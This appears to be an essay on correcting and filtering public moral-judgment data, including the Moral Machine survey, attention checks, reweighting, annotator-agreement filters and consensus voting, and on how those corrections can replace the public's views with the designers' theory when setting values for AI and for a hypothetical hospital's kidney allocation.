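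The German rule matches the corrected survey results quite well. Savulescu and colleagues explain that the commission forbade cars to change course to sacrifice people who were not involved, rather than have them give everyone an equal chance. Paulo and colleagues found in 2025 that the most popular combination was also to ignore personal features and stay on course. This match does not show that the rule is right, because, as Savulescu and colleagues note, the public's preference for doing nothing may only be a bias towards the status quo.

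### Objections to using the data at all

The philosopher John Harris calls the experiment "useless". In a passage that Paulo and colleagues quote, he compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. He complains that the site collected thoughtless answers from uninformed people who were, in effect, playing a computer game. He also cites two English cases to show how seriously the law treats such decisions. In one, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In the other, judges allowed doctors to separate conjoined twins only after a long legal process, knowing that the weaker twin would die.

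The complaint about thoughtless answers is a reason to correct the data, and better surveys could address much of it. Harris's other objection is that no poll should decide who lives, however carefully people answer. Correcting the data cannot address that objection, but the Moral Machine team did not propose such a poll. Jean-François Bonnefon, a member of the team, wrote that he had nothing against trusting specialists but found it unfortunate that the German commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, particularly where the specialists disagreed.

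Paulo and colleagues add that the law can change, and that a government regulating cars in advance is in a different position from sailors in an emergency. They also doubt that philosophers' intuitions are reliable enough to replace the public's, given the evidence that order and framing affect them. These replies justify asking the public but not copying its answers into cars. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) made this narrower objection in a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The objection seems right about the raw averages. A regulator who relied on them would have cars favor executives over homeless people, even though the site's own visitors rejected that preference on the sliders.

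### The averages as a standard for AI

AI researchers still compare language models with people on these dilemmas, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models come close to the human averages. Such agreement is useful for testing whether a model can predict people's choices in this format, but it is a poor measure of whether the model has good values, or even values that people would endorse.

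A model that reproduced all nine AMCEs exactly would spare executives over homeless people about 68% of the time and women over men about 56% of the time. A score based on closeness to the human averages would rank it above an otherwise identical model that ignored status and gender. But most people chose to ignore status and gender when given that option, both on the sliders and in Bigman and Gray's studies.

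Cleaning the Moral Machine dataset more thoroughly would not fix the problem, because the question did not let visitors choose equal treatment. Researchers could remove automated accounts and people who judged only a few cases, but every preference kept its direction when Awad and colleagues analyzed only each visitor's first complete session. Dropping countries would not help either, since the remaining visitors had the same options.

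A developer could instead train a model on the choices and then try to remove a bias it has learned. The developer could justify removing a status or gender bias by pointing to what people said when they could choose equal treatment. For age, that justification would depend on whether the developer trusted the sliders or the survey.

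## Who is lost when judgments are filtered

The Moral Machine team deleted less than 0.1% of the answers it collected. Most survey researchers delete far more, and the people they exclude often differ from the people they keep. If the excluded people also make different moral judgments, leaving them out changes the result.

### Who fails attention checks

In 2014 Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances found that young, Black, male and less educated Americans failed attention checks more often than others. *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar pattern. Other studies have found smaller differences. For *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias*, participants read a short news-style passage and answered factual questions about it. Only age and race consistently predicted how well they did, and the paper calls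 those correlations modest. But non-white participants generally did 10 to 20 percentage points worse than white ones, so a hospital that excluded everyone who failed would lose a larger share of its non-white participants.

Much of this evidence comes from people who volunteer for online surveys, but Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, studied 4,026 members of a panel drawn at random from the German population. Halfway through a survey, participants saw a question about leaving the European Union. The text above it included an instruction to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. Rettig and Blom randomly varied the length of that text. When it was 58 words long, 79% of participants clicked on the logo, but only 41% did when it was 347 words long.

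Overall, 61% passed. The last column of the table gives each group's estimated pass rate, based on its share of the sample before and after the exclusions.

| | Share of full sample | Share after exclusions | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% | 65% |
| Men | 51.8% | 48.4% | 57% |
| Youngest age group | 13.3% | 11.8% | 54% |
| Low education | 15.5% | 13.2% | 52% |
| High education | 33.2% | 35.8% | 66% |

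Education made a clear difference here, although Rettig and Blom read the 2014 American study as finding barely any. They rightly conclude that removing inattentive people is likely to leave a biased sample, but the bias is fairly small. The check removed 39% of respondents, yet none of these shares moved by more than 3.4 percentage points. Longer texts didn't widen the gaps between groups.

Some of the gaps may come from the attention check itself. In YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting*, removing a line break raised the pass rate among people with small screens. Young, poor and less educated people are more likely to answer on a phone, so a badly laid out check can exclude them because of their device. Phones don't seem to make people careless in general, since the Germans who used one passed more often than others of the same age. A few people also fail because they read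 the instruction and refuse to follow it.

Filtering by response time can hide the problem, because the remaining sample can match the population even when the filter has kept and removed the wrong people. When Rettig and Blom excluded everyone who took less than 0.3 seconds per word, the share of highly educated people stayed almost exactly the same, but two kinds of error had canceled out. The limit excluded many people who had passed the logo check, 44% of whom were highly educated, probably because they read fast. It also kept people who had failed the check, only 26% of whom were highly educated.

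### What reweighting repairs

Suppose 1,000 people, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority group, say whether waiting time should count when a hospital allocates kidneys. In the survey, 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority fail an attention check. Within each group, the people who fail have the same mix of opinions as the people who pass.

| | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
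| Respondents | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Said yes | 560 (70%) | 60 (30%) | 620 (62%) |
| Passed the check | 720 | 120 | 840 |
| Passed and said yes | 504 (70%) | 36 (30%) | 540 (64.3%) |

The minority's share of the sample falls from 20% to 14.3%, and the total rises from 62% to 64.3%, though nobody changed their mind. The rise equals the minority's lost share (5.7 points) multiplied by the difference between the groups' opinions (40 points). A shift of 2.3 points would narrowly reverse the hospital's original vote of 520 to 480, but it would not overturn a clear majority. The shift will usually be smaller. In the German panel, the share of people with low education fell by 2.3 points, so even a 40-point difference of opinion would move the total by less than one point.

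Reweighting can undo this. The hospital counts each remaining minority member 1.4 times and each remaining majority member 0.93 times, and the total returns to 62%.

Reweighting works only if the minority members who passed answered as those who failed would have if they had paid attention. Suppose instead that 40% of those who passed said yes, but only 15% of those who failed would have done so if they had paid attention. The minority's true figure is still 30% and the true total is still 62%. After the exclusions, the survey result is 65.7%, and reweighting lowers it only to 64%. The hospital can't reweight for a characteristic it never recorded, such as religion. Reweighting also doesn't replace lost information. With 120 minority members instead of 200, the margin of error on their answers grows from about 6 percentage points to 8.

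Exclusion can also help a minority. If the 80 members who failed had clicked at random, they would have given about 40 of the group's 60 yes answers. Only about 20 of the 120 attentive members, or 17%, would have said yes, so the raw figure of 30% would have understated the group's disagreement with everyone else.

Careless respondents can appear to belong to a minority, because someone who ticks boxes at random will sometimes tick "yes" to a question about identity. In the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, 29% of the 839 people who said they were transgender also contradicted themselves about abortion or policing, about three times the rate in the whole sample. Excluding them increased Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among transgender voters from 59 points to 69.

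Rettig and Blom recommend shortening the text so that more people read it. That would keep far more respondents than reweighting could. But the hospital also needs to explain remission, and each added sentence will lose some readers, so it should cut everything else first.

### Filters that use agreement

An attention check can work without considering anyone's moral verdicts, but other common filters compare each person's answers with everyone else's. Some drop the answers furthest from the average. Others score each person's reliability by how often they agree with the rest, then remove the lowest scorers or give their answers less weight. Still others remove cases instead of people, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with contested stories.

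Reliability scores make sense when there is one right answer, such as whether a photo shows a dog. In a moral survey they can rank dissenters below people who click at random. Suppose that 80% of respondents belong to one group and 20% to another, that everyone is attentive, and that each group is unanimous. The groups choose different patients in a proportion $d$ of the cases. A member of the smaller group then agrees with the average respondent in a share of cases equal to

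$$(1-d) + 0.2\,d = 1 - 0.8\,d.$$

Someone who clicks at random agrees half the time. If the groups differ on half of the cases, dissenters score 60%, which is still better than random clicking. If the groups differ on more than 62.5% of the cases, dissenters score worse than random clicking, and a filter would remove them first. This is more likely in studies of hard choices, because researchers often pick divisive cases on purpose.

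Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on real raters. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered had kept the answers of known spammers, people whose work had failed quality checks, in a form suitable for the test. In one, DICES-350, 123 people, 19 of whom counted as spammers, rated the same 350 items for harmful language. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, about their working conditions.

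The study compared three ways of scoring raters. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance. CrowdTruth also uses agreement but penalizes people less for disagreeing about ambiguous items. MACE is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer and how often they answer without regard to it.

In DICES-350, 85% of the raters were genuine, so removing nobody would classify 85% of them correctly. Kappa and MACE did better than that only when they removed a few people, and they worked best when they removed 2–4% of raters, which is five people at most. On the crowdworker survey, none of the methods beat removing nobody. When the researchers removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion fastest.

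The methods failed partly because they assume that spammers answer erratically. Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with many people and so gets a good score. Fleisig and colleagues also tested the methods by adding artificial spammers. All three methods were fairly good at finding those who answered at random, but only MACE found those who always gave the most common answer, and only in DICES-350.

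Two datasets are not much evidence, and some people labeled as spammers may have answered in good faith. But the explanation doesn't depend on these datasets. Any score based on agreement will rank people who copy the majority above people who disagree with it, so the hospital should not use such a score on divisive cases.

### Separating groups before removing noise

Researchers who label data for AI have developed several ways to preserve disagreement among annotators. In 2021 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Mark Díaz argued for publishing each annotator's labels instead of only the majority's. The next year they described models that predict each annotator's answers separately. Also in 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced "jury learning", in which a model predicts the verdicts of a simulated jury. The developer decides which kinds of people sit on the jury,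 and so has to state openly whose judgments count.

These methods keep careless answers along with the dissent. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that researchers fix disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions and record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to do so with NUTMEG, a model that changes one assumption in MACE. MACE assumes that each item has a single true answer, while NUTMEG assumes that each item has one true answer for each group. NUTMEG therefore estimates a person's reliability by comparing their answers with those of their own group.

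A test of NUTMEG used 150 simulated annotators, split 80 to 20 between two groups, with five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed about more items, the standard methods became worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability also had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A hospital using MACE could mistake careful annotators who disagree with the majority for unreliable ones.

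Small groups remain a problem. If a group makes up 20% of annotators and five random people label each item, about a third of the items will get no label from that group (0.8⁵ = 0.33). In the simulations, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. Recruiting more people from the small group would therefore help more than enlarging the whole sample.

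The simulation also suits the method because everyone in a simulated group holds the same opinion. On real data, NUTMEG improved predictions of how polite people found a text but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Moral disagreement often cuts across demographic groups. If the hospital sorted respondents by sex and most women thought age should count, a woman who disagreed would still look unreliable. Sorting people by their opinions would avoid this, but people who share an odd pattern of answers might be a moral minority or might all have always clicked the option on the left.

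### How averaging treats a minority

A minority can lose influence even if nobody filters it out. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed building a policy for driverless cars from about 18 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. The method fits a set of weights to each person's choices, then averages the weights across people.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what this averaging does to a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. They assume that everyone in a group has the same weights. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the wider the angle $\varphi$ between the arrows, the more cases the groups disagree about. If the cases vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on a proportion $\varphi/180°$ of them. The averaged arrow lies between the two,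 at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

The minority's view prevails in $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed cases. The table gives this fraction for the minority in the earlier example, before and after the attention check reduced its share of the sample.

| Cases the groups disagree about | Disputes won by a 20% minority | Disputes won by a 14.3% minority |
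|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 16% | 11% |
| 67% | 12% | 7% |
| 83% | 6% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. An attention check that barely changes the overall total can therefore reduce the minority's wins by about a third. If the hospital fits weights to everyone's choices, it should reweight the sample first.

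People can also gain by lying about their preferences. The majority can cancel out whatever the minority reports by exaggerating its own weights in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues show that if the two groups settle on stable answers, the majority gets its way whenever they disagree.

The paper's title is a little unfair to averaging. If a simple majority vote decided each case, a minority like this one would lose every dispute, even if everyone was honest. A rule that picks one person at random and follows their preferences would let the minority win its full 20% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying. But few patients would accept losing a kidney because of which person was picked.

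### What consensus rules leave out

AI developers have also asked the public directly how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organizers removed proposals they considered duplicate, irrelevant, hateful or nonsensical. The voting software, Polis, identified two opinion groups, and the organizers favored rules that had support in both, so divisive proposals dropped out.

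Polis measures this kind of support by multiplying the share of each group that agrees. Consider how it would score three proposals in a population split 80 to 20:

| Proposal | Majority agrees | Minority agrees | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Liked by the majority | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Liked by the minority | 30% | 90% | 42% | 0.27 |

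The rule protects the minority from the second proposal, which would have won a simple vote. It also rejects the third, which may be the one the minority cares about most. The public's list of rules leaves out every question that divides the groups, so the developer has to decide those some other way. The rule is a reasonable way to find common ground, but the developer should publish the rejected proposals and their votes so that nobody mistakes the list for everything the public wanted.

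In 2025, OpenAI instead asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible chatbot replies, compared the rankings with its own rules, and chose which of the resulting changes to the rules to adopt. Most of the filtering that matters in such an exercise happens when the company makes that choice. Outsiders can check the choice if the company publishes the participants' answers and its reasons for overruling them.

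### Checking people against themselves

Some minority answers should be removed, and agreement can help identify them when a case is nearly unanimous. If hardly any attentive person would choose a patient, most votes for that patient are random clicks, as the section on careless answers explained. But if 20% of respondents click at random and 30% of attentive people would choose the patient, only 29% of that patient's votes are random. Dissenters are therefore probably careless if they dissent on several nearly unanimous cases, but probably not if the cases are divisive.

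Whether people agree is a poor test for prejudice. A filter that removes unusual answers might catch the 60 respondents who voted against A because of A's religion, but in a town where most people shared their prejudice, it would remove the people who didn't.

The best available test for carelessness is response stability on easy cases. Suppose the hospital shows six such cases twice, swaps the patients' positions the second time, and keeps anyone who chooses the same patient both times in at least five of them. A random clicker has an 11% chance of passing. Someone who always clicks on the left will always fail, which solves a problem that most of the agreement scores could not solve. Someone with a 90% chance of repeating each answer has an 89% chance of passing, even if nobody else in the survey agrees with them.

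The cases have to be easy because, as the repeated surveys showed, attentive people often reverse themselves on close ones.

Even this test can change the result, as happened when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters. The hospital should therefore publish each group's pass rate. If one group fails much more often than the others, the hospital should try shorter descriptions and a better screen layout before excluding anyone.

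## When correction replaces the data with the designers' theory

The hospital doesn't need an opinion about who should get a kidney to check whether people give the same answers when easy cases are repeated. Many other corrections depend on a moral opinion. The more a correction depends on the designers' view of a question, the less anyone can learn about that question from the corrected data.

### A scale of filters

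The hospital could correct its 1,000 votes in stages, starting with the corrections that need the least moral theory. Suppose 45 of the 60 people who voted against A because of A's religion say, when asked, that religion should not count, while the other 15 say it should. The hospital also explains "in remission" to the 120 people who misread it. As before, 90 of them reply, 36 voting for A and 54 for B. Each row adds one correction to those above it.

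| Correction | What it relies on | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 480 | 520 | 48% |
| Drop the 100 random clickers | Signs of inattention | 430 | 470 | 48% |
| Drop the 45 who broke their own rule about religion | Respondents' stated standards | 430 | 425 | 50% |
| Explain remission and use the new answers | Medical facts | 446 | 379 | 54% |
| Drop the 15 who think religion should count | The moral view behind the vote | 446 | 364 | 55% |
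| Drop the 350 careful respondents who chose A for waiting longer | The moral view behind the vote | 96 | 364 | 21% |

An inattention filter that doesn't take into account which patient a person chose can still shift the result indirectly if the people who fail it judge differently from those who pass.

Even filtering by people's own standards requires researchers to decide what to do when a person's rule and vote conflict. The 45 people were probably prejudiced, but a respondent who says that dependents should not count and then chooses a mother of four may have either broken a good rule or discovered that the rule was wrong. Always deleting the vote gives rules priority over verdicts on cases, whereas reflective equilibrium allows either to be revised. The researchers also decide which standards to ask about.

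When designers correct factual mistakes, their own views enter through their choice of which facts to provide. A hospital that explains what remission means but says nothing about dialysis has chosen which mistakes to correct, even though the meaning of remission is undisputed. Some apparent facts, such as whether a condition makes a life worse, also include a value judgment.

The last two rows use the same method. Almost everyone rejects counting a patient's religion, while many careful people would count waiting time, and this is a good reason to treat the two groups differently. But it is a moral reason and doesn't concern the quality of the answers. Once the hospital removes the 350, B's lead reflects the designers' opinion of waiting time rather than the public's.

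### How a filter can destroy evidence

A standard result in probability theory shows what the designers lose. If T and R are rival theories, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{data})}{P(R \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid T)}{P(\text{data} \mid R)}.$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the data support T over R. Suppose T is the view that age should not matter, and R is the view that the young should come first. If 70% of respondents favor the young, and that result has a probability of 0.1 under T and 0.5 under R, the raw data support R over T by five to one. Someone who started with even odds should now think R is about 83% likely.

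Now suppose the designers delete every verdict that rests on age. In the cleaned data, people will appear to ignore age whichever theory is true. This result has probability 1 under both theories, so the ratio is 1, and the person who started with even odds still has even odds, however many answers the designers collect.

The figures of 0.1 and 0.5 depend on people's verdicts having some connection with what is right. Someone who accepts Singer's argument about evolved emotions might expect people to favor the young regardless of what is right. For that person, the ratio was 1 before any filtering, so it is reasonable to ignore the age verdicts, but not to delete them and then cite the cleaned data as support for T.

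A good filter instead makes each answer stronger evidence. Suppose an attentive respondent favors the young 70% of the time if R is true and 40% of the time if T is true, so that one such vote supports R over T by 1.75 to 1. If a fifth of respondents click at random, the percentages become 66 and 42, and the same vote supports R by only 1.57 to 1. Removing the random clickers restores the ratio to 1.75 to 1.

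Many filters remove only some of the evidence. A filter that deletes 60% of the votes for the young would turn 700 votes against 300 into 280 against 300, so a public that clearly favors the young would seem almost evenly split. The output still depends on what people think, since an evenly split public would produce 200 votes against 500. A reader who knows the deletion rate can work back to the original 70%, but will be misled without it.

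### Whether a preference against saving disabled people is a mistake

Savulescu and colleagues describe research in which people always prioritized a non-disabled person over a disabled one, even when the disability was mild. Whether to screen out this preference depends on whether disability is a disadvantage, which is disputed.

Some people think disability is merely a difference. They regard the preference for saving patients without disabilities as a prejudice comparable to racism, so they would remove it from the data before comparing the data with moral theories. They can point to evidence that people, even doctors, badly misjudge what living with a disability would be like, and that disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. Others think some disabilities would be disadvantages even in a society without prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that severity may matter.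 People who did not know which patient they would be might toss a coin between a blind patient and a sighted one, but would strongly prefer to save a conscious patient over a permanently unconscious one.

Two research teams could therefore screen the same answers, each describing its decision as data cleaning, and publish opposite accounts of the public's preferences.

The hospital can settle part of this by telling respondents what disabled people report about their own lives and then asking again. If most people dropped the preference, it had rested on a factual mistake. But someone could accept the evidence and still think there is more to a good life than satisfaction, or that people become satisfied by lowering their expectations. Someone else could agree that blindness is a disadvantage but deny that it weakens anyone's claim to be saved. These are moral disagreements, so the hospital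 should leave the remaining votes in the data and let the panel decide openly whether to overrule them.

### Laundering preferences by people's own standards

The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends a general version of this screening. His *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995) distinguishes input filters, which exclude certain preferences, from output filters, which count every preference but forbid certain results. A hospital with an output filter would count the prejudiced votes but prohibit allocating kidneys by religion.

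Goodin prefers input filters because a government that counts a humiliating preference shows disrespect even if the preference never wins. An output filter also lets prejudiced people express their prejudice through the remaining options, for example by voting against patients from a certain part of the city. These are good reasons to exclude such votes from the decision, but not from the published record.

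Goodin wanted to justify laundering without appealing to ideals that people might not share, and found five grounds within people's own preferences:

- A choice may misrepresent what the person wants, for instance because they lacked information.
- People may agree to give up preferences about how others live if everyone else does the same.
- A person may have a preference that they wish they did not have.
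- A preference may conflict with what the person's other aims imply. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt still needs good health for almost everything else they plan to do.
- The reason for counting preferences may itself exclude some. If a government counts what people want out of sympathy for them, sympathy gives it no reason to help a sadist cause suffering.

The ground closest to what most respondents would call correction is that people sometimes have preferences they wish they didn't have. Even here, Goodin concedes in a note that strength alone gives no reason to favor a weak wish to be rid of a desire over the strong desire itself. Favoring the wish requires a further idea, such as self-respect.

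The ground of implied preferences gives the theorist much more freedom. Goodin argues that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's dignity. The sadist's own desires therefore imply that public policy should respect human dignity, even if the sadist demands the opposite. The argument is ingenious, but few sadists would recognize the conclusion as their own view. The appeal to sympathy is more convincing, though it depends on a theory of why preferences matter. Goodin acknowledges that people may want to launder preferences more thoroughly than these five grounds allow, and would then need outside ideals.

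People also launder their own preferences when they have to decide something together. Goodin cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that villagers often did not vote on public works the way they had said they would. Community concerns became more important as the discussion went on. The hospital could imitate this by asking respondents for a reason they would be willing to give both patients. Some people would hide their prejudice and still vote according to it, but the respondents, rather than the designers, would decide which preferences to withdraw.

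### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Economists face a similar problem when people's choices depend on how the options are presented. Many treat the inconsistency as an error and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner self, and that psychological quirks keep the person's choices from reflecting that self's preferences.

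In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so lowering the first figure, raising the second, or averaging the two would each rest on an assumption.

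Better reasoning might not help either. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then suppose that he has perfect information, intelligence and self-control. If his reasons for choosing cake and fruit don't settle which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Even with these improvements, he could be just as sensitive to the display.

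The statistician Leonard Savage gave a real example in 1954. He considered two choices between gambles:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2.5 million |

Like many people, Savage preferred the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. His own theory required him to pick the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. He redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets and saw that the options differed on only 11 of them. In both choices, he was therefore deciding whether to give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he switched to the safer option in the second choice and said he had "corrected an error".

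Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had simply found a third situation in which he felt surer of himself and used it to decide the other two. They don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it led him to the only correct answer. They suggest that economists call the practice regularization, which means making data fit a model. For example, an unemployment map that needs one home for each person has to assign a single home to people who have two, but nobody claims that this shows where they really live.

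The hospital should use this label for many of its adjustments. If a respondent cares only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many, then a model that adds the same weight for each dependent simplifies that person's values. The hospital should not present the result as what the respondent would think on reflection.

The objection does not apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. A respondent who misreads "in remission" makes a similar mistake, about something outside their own mind. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates informed preferences from ideal ones and argues that the informed kind does not need an inner rational agent. That seems right for the misreaders, since the hospital only has to explain the term and ask again.

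### Extrapolating what everyone would want

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a far more ambitious correction as a goal for AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing humans would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it did, had considered all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act on these extrapolated wishes only to the extent that most people would share them. Arbital presents this as a goal only for developers who are extremely confident they can align an AI with a complicated target.

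The proposal is attractive because the developers do not write a list of values. But they still choose which improvements to include and what counts as agreement. Those choices would matter little if every reasonable way of improving people led to the same wishes, but different ways might lead to different wishes.

Suppose one simulated version of a respondent spends a month with dialysis patients before studying survival statistics, while another does the same things in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information, but one might choose A and the other B. The developers could ask the actual respondent which process to trust, but the respondent's views about how to reflect may be as poorly informed as the original vote. If they asked an improved respondent instead, they would have to know which one to ask, and each might approve of the process that produced it, as people who have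 joined a cult often approve of how they were recruited.

The hospital cannot simulate anyone's reflection, but it can randomize whether real respondents meet patients or read statistics first. If both groups split between A and B in the same proportions, the order probably does not matter much. If the proportions differ, the hospital has no single informed opinion to report.

### Disowned biases and missing questions

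Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg can reply that correction need not impose anything on people, since people themselves reject ignorance and bias. This defense is strong when a respondent agrees that the judgment was ignorant or biased. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg recognize that opponents often accuse each other of bias, and they propose to settle such disputes by predicting what each side would say without it. But to predict this, the researchers must first decide what counts as bias. If one side thinks that favoring the young is a prejudice and the other thinks it is fair, the prediction will depend on whose definition the researchers use. The same problem arises when researchers decide which cases are alike.

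Another reply is that raw data are not neutral either, because leaving out a question removes opinions from the results more thoroughly than any later filter could. As Savulescu and colleagues point out, visitors to the Moral Machine were never asked whether they would save members of their own ethnic group or religion first, although smaller studies have found that many people favor compatriots and some discriminate by race. The Moral Machine team also did not report on whether people who caused the danger should bear more of the risk, which the German commission considered important.

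Researchers cannot avoid moral choices by refusing to correct anything, because they still choose which questions to ask. But if a published questionnaire has no questions about religion, readers can see that, and they will not conclude that people ignored religion. If researchers ask about religion, delete the answers that relied on it and publish the rest, readers may well conclude that people ignored it.

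### Testing the filters

Designers should fix their filters before they see the votes. Suppose five filters seem reasonable, and each has an 80% chance of giving the result the designers hope for if their theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If they choose one filter in advance, a favorable result is four times as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. If they try all five and report any favorable result, they are almost certain to find one if the theory is right, but they also have a 67% chance of finding one if it is wrong. The reported result is then only about 1.5 times as likely if the theory is right. This calculation treats the filters as independent. Real filters overlap, so trying several would usually weaken the evidence less than this.

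A filter can be biased even if it is fixed in advance. Bigman and Gray registered their attention checks beforehand, but one check was easier to pass for people who had chosen equal treatment. The hospital should therefore also publish the result after each correction, as in the table of votes above. Readers could then see that A takes the lead when the hospital enforces people's own rule about religion, widens that lead when people learn what remission means, and loses it only when the designers reject waiting time. A reader who disagreed with one correction could use the result in the row before it.

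Having two teams correct the same survey would show how much the result depends on who does the correcting. The hospital could ask a team of utilitarians and a team that believes in equal claims to write separate filters without seeing how anyone voted. If the corrected results agree, the teams' disagreement did not affect the outcome, but the teams might still share an assumption that neither noticed. The hospital should therefore choose teams that differ in more than their moral theory, and publish both results if they disagree.

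An easier test is for the hospital to replace every vote with a coin toss and run the same filters. If the filters favor neither side, about half of the remaining votes should be for A. If a filter deletes 60% of the votes for A because A has waited longer, A's share will fall to about 29%. The filter must have caused that gap, since the coin tosses contained no opinions. If the filter deletes all the votes for A, all the remaining votes will be for B.

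Shuffling misses some biases because it breaks the connection between people and their opinions. Suppose an attention check removes many young people, and the young tend to favor B. The check lowers B's share of the real votes, but the shuffled votes still split evenly. The hospital needs pass rates for each group to find that problem. Shuffling also cannot test re-elicitation, because people cannot reconsider a judgment that was assigned to them at random.

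Finally, the hospital could show people their original verdict and the corrected one, and ask which they would stand by. This is the most direct test of whether a correction applies people's own standards. Because respondents may defer to anything labeled a correction, the hospital should hide the labels, randomize the order and include some sham corrections that change the verdict for no reason. If 65% of people accept the real corrections and 50% accept the sham ones, most of the apparent support is probably just willingness to go along. People who reject a correction may be prejudiced or may have a reason that the designers missed, but in either case the hospital can no longer say that it is only helping them apply their own values.

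### Stating the designers' values openly

Designers who already know what they want a system to do can write it down instead of extracting it from filtered data. Anthropic did this in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic explains why Claude should act in certain ways, keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases, and states which aims should generally come first when they conflict. Readers know that a company wrote these reasons and can disagree with them.

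An openly stated theory has an advantage over one that designers have hidden in a filter. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers should talk about values instead of measuring how ethical an AI system is, because they then have to say which values they mean and whose they are. They warn that a company could train a driverless car on survey answers, test it against the same answers and advertise it as more ethical than its competitors, although the test measures only agreement with those answers. If the company had first deleted the verdicts it disliked, the test would partly measure agreement with the company.

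Openness does not give a company the right to decide for everyone, and designers who write a document without consulting the public can miss relevant considerations. They can reduce both problems by listing the few things they will not leave to a vote and using survey data for the rest. The hospital could announce that religion will never affect who gets a kidney, whatever the public says, and then ask people how to weigh waiting time against years of life gained. It would not need to filter opinions about waiting time, because it would not have decided the answer in advance.
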